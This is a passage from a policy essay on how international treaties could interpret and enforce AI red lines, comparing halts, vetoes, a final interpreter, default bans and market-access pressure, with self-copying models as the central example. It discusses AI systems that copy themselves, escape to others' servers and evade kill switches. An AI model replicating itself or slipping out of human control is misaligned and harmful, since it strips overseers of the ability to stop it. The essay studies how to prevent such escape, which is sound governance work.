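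The order also couldn't bind countries outside the tuna convention, whose catches had risen considerably since 1996. The judges could only tell the three parties to seek an agreement with them. South Korea joined the convention in 2001. Other countries can wait for an outsider to join when a fish stock is declining over years, but an AI developer in an outside state could cause a catastrophe with a single release.

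Interpreters could also abuse the power to halt. If twenty of them each triggered a 30-day halt in turn, they could delay a safe model for 600 days. A treaty could require them all to raise any objections at the same time, and allow a further halt only on new evidence.

It is harder to say what should happen if the reviewing body can't reach a decision. B's allies on that body can win by stalling if the halt lapses after a deadline, and A's allies can do the same if it continues. When the harm would be irreversible, the halt should continue, even though a tied vote then amounts to a refusal. A developer could then gain little by capturing half of the reviewing body, but a rival that wanted to keep that developer out of the market could gain a lot.

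The "kill switch" Mottley wants for Barbados would also halt an AI system, but only one running as a service on the company's servers. It would not stop a runaway copy on someone else's servers.

### Heller's empty shops

The American property lawyer Michael Heller gave the best-known argument against many vetoes in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998). When anyone may use a pasture, people tend to overuse it. Heller called the opposite case an anticommons, where so many people can forbid the use of something that hardly anyone uses it. After communism ended, many shops in Moscow stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Different bodies held the rights to lease a shop, occupy it and collect the rent, and a trader needed them all to agree.

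Permanent vetoes over AI releases could have the same effect even if every interpreter thought the system was safe. Suppose a release is worth $10 billion to the developer, and each of ten interpreters demands a concession that would cost the developer $1.5 billion, such as a new data centre or cheap access for its civil service. The developer could afford six concessions, but all ten would cost $15 billion, so it abandons the release. The earlier model left this out because its interpreters blocked safe systems only by mistake.

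Heller's argument has less force when a prohibition is safety-critical, because an unreleased model may have been dangerous, whereas an empty shop is only a waste. But the traders who couldn't use the shops sold from kiosks instead, and a developer facing ten vetoes might similarly release a model without any review, by moving to a state outside the treaty or publishing the model's files anonymously.

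An interpreter has less power to demand concessions for withdrawing an objection if the objection can only halt a release temporarily. A treaty could also limit the number of recognised interpreters, require each objection to cite a test result, and ban such concessions.

### One reading for a narrow core

A treaty could also give a final interpreter power over a short list of prohibitions meant to prevent catastrophe and leave the rest to several interpreters. Developers would wait for the final interpreter's ruling on anything on the list, while each of the other interpreters' rulings would apply only in its own country. According to Xinhua, Mottley said in Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A short list would leave most of that freedom intact.

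The parties would have to choose what goes on the list. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of a forum council, proposes that a red line should be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere. These tests sensibly exclude defamation, because countries define it differently, and discrimination, because their laws protect different groups.

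However, Russell and the others concede that a ban on advising people about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because whether advice is effective depends on the user's intent and prior knowledge. The clarity test would therefore count against one of the prohibitions that most belong on the list. Unclear wording is a reason to have a final interpreter, because people will dispute an unclear rule more than a clear one. A better test is whether the harm would be irreversible and whether it would cross borders.

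Self-copying belongs on the list by that standard, but the interpreter's answer still depends on the wording. The forum's version prohibits the act of an AI system autonomously copying itself, so an interpreter could adopt C's reading and wait for that to happen. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese and Western scientists, chose stricter wording. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires that no system "be able to copy or improve itself" unless humans explicitly approve and help, and the word "able" favours A's reading.

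A final interpreter could still adopt B's reading of that sentence and permit the model's release everywhere. Making only the final interpreter's refusals binding would guard against this. The developer would then need permission from both the final interpreter and a national one, so B couldn't permit the release alone. This wouldn't help A if the final interpreter and B made the same mistake, so A would also need the power to trigger a halt.

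The main weakness is capture, since a company that wins over the single body gains access to the whole world. Disputes could also arise over what the list covers. B might argue that the model is an ordinary product, while the final interpreter might stretch the word "catastrophic" to gain power. The tuna judges' approach to jurisdiction suggests that a model that appears at first sight to fall on the list could stay unreleased until the final interpreter decided whether it did.

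The membership of a final interpreter is also hard to settle. Guterres said that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies, allAfrica reported. A final interpreter would cover little of the danger if those two countries ignored it, but giving them joint control could lead to deadlock whenever they disagreed.

### A ban until the developer proves its case

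A halt works only if an interpreter notices the danger in time. Under a default ban, a release is unlawful until the developer has persuaded an interpreter that the system complies with the prohibition. The system stays unreleased until then, whether or not anyone has objected.

IDAIS wants to put this burden on developers, who could meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Russell and the other council members suggest certification based on a safety case, which Britain's Ministry of Defence defines as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

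What the developer has to prove depends on who reads the rule.

- Under B's reading, the developer has to show that the product doesn't copy itself with its safeguards on. To show with 95% confidence that this happens less than once in a million uses, it would need about 3 million clean attempts instead of 400.
- Under A's reading, no number of tests with the safeguards on would be enough. The developer would have to remove the ability itself, for instance by retraining the model until it could no longer copy itself in any test.
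- Under C's reading, the developer would meet the burden on the first day, because nobody has seen the model copy itself outside a test.

A default ban therefore settles who loses when evidence is missing, but not what the evidence must show. If one interpreter's approval is enough, the developer can still look for the most lenient interpreter. To stop the loosest reading from prevailing, a default ban needs an agreed reading of the prohibition and a rule that the developer can't choose its interpreter.

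An interpreter can abuse a default ban without refusing anything, by asking for one more test. Kelsey delayed thalidomide by asking for more evidence, and she had good reasons, but an official protecting a domestic company could make much the same requests. Interpreters could reduce this risk by publishing in advance which test results would be enough for approval.

Capture may also make a default ban stricter. Companies that have already met the burden of proof may want to keep it expensive for newcomers. And if developers can't yet prove that many current systems are safe, as the OECD post acknowledged, the ban would stop most of them for years. That delay could be worthwhile for a ban on self-copying, but it would be hard to defend for a ban on posing as a human. It would also give developers more reason to move to a state outside the treaty.

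### Access to markets

Market access is the only one of the five arrangements that puts pressure on a state outside the treaty. IDAIS proposed making access to global markets depend on an international audit of whether a country's own rules meet common standards. The auditors would judge B's regulator, and the states that control market access would act on the findings.

If the auditors found B's reading of "able" too loose, every AI developer in B's territory, including those that had nothing to do with the self-copying model, could lose its customers in the member states. The developers would then have a reason to press B to change its reading.

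Aviation regulators already use this kind of pressure. In January 2014 the FAA decided that India's aviation authority didn't meet international standards, which stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors, and the FAA restored India's rating in April 2015.

Whether the threat works on a particular developer depends on how much it sells to member states. If it earns $R$ a year, a share $m$ of that comes from member states, and following the common reading would cost it $K$ a year, it has a commercial reason to comply when

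$$mR > K.$$

Suppose the developer earns $50 billion and complying would cost $5 billion. It will comply if member states provide more than 10% of its revenue. A military laboratory and a group that gives its models away have no foreign sales, so the threat of losing them wouldn't restrain either one.

The condition must also cover what a developer does abroad. If A excludes only the dangerous model, the developer can sell a safer version in A and the dangerous one in B. The member states must act before the release, because closing a market doesn't recall copies that have already escaped. Developers in B's territory should therefore lose market access during any dispute about B's reading, and regain it once the auditors are satisfied.

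### Macron's version

Macron would make market access depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, a weaker condition than the one IDAIS proposed. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with common technical standards. But as Stanciuc noted, the Call has no shared risk limits. A developer could therefore sign it and still follow B's reading. Macron's condition would do more to stop the loosest reading if the common framework required testing without safeguards and set a result that a model had to achieve.

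European governments might also hesitate to enforce the condition. Google and Meta weren't among the signatories when the Call was announced, so enforcing it then would have meant giving up their models. Around the time of the 2026 G7 meeting, a US government directive forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline over a potential security issue, which Anthropic thought unwarranted. SecurityWeek reported that Macron pleaded forcefully for the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself. He can't easily threaten to shut out American models while pleading for access to them.

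The dependence goes beyond models. *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in December that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. She wanted Europe to invest where its dependence was riskiest, and eight large European companies pledged to work together on AI. If they succeed, Europe could more credibly threaten to close its market. But it would also have an industry to protect, so Washington could reasonably suspect that a European ban on an American model had little to do with safety.

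Europe has one unusually strong source of leverage in the Dutch company ASML, whose machines are essential for making the most advanced chips. Like Congress in the ABM dispute, Europe controls something the other side needs. But it can't withhold machines that ASML has already delivered.

The Anthropic episode also shows how much depends on the developer's own government, which had direct power over the company and needed no treaty to use it. If that government stays outside the arrangement, the members lose the quickest way to stop a model, and every restriction they accept gives developers another reason to move to its territory. The United States or China might accept the loss of foreign customers, since each has a large home market and its own supply of chips. The other states would then have to bargain with that country. The United States and China both belong to the G20, and Britain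 intends to make AI a priority of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews.

### Matching the arrangement to the harm

If a harm is local and reversible, Brandeis's case for experiments applies, and there is little reason to impose more than a low minimum standard. Heller's objection is also strongest here, because vetoes would block useful systems to prevent harms that people could repair later.

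For deceptive chatbots, a minimum standard for interpreting the prohibition can work even across borders, because an operator can switch the chatbot off, which leaves time to enforce the standard. Developers whose government ignores it would lose market access.

If mass surveillance could keep a government in power permanently, people need an interpreter that the government doesn't control, such as an independent court, and that can block the surveillance before it begins. The government may ignore the interpreter's order, and other states will probably be able to put pressure on it only through trade and diplomacy.

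When a harm is irreversible and crosses borders, no single arrangement is enough. A default ban needs an agreed reading, which a final interpreter can supply. That interpreter can be wrong, so A, B and C should each keep the power to halt a release the interpreter has permitted if they find new evidence. Market access is the main way to influence states that never joined.

| | Harm stays local | Harm crosses borders |
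|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Several readings above a low floor (example: social scoring that a later government can delete) | A floor, with market access as the incentive to respect it (example: a chatbot that poses as a human) |
| **Irreversible** | A temporary halt that a body independent of the government can trigger (example: mass surveillance that entrenches a government) | One reading with a default ban, temporary halts on new evidence, and market access as pressure on outsiders (example: a model that can copy itself) |
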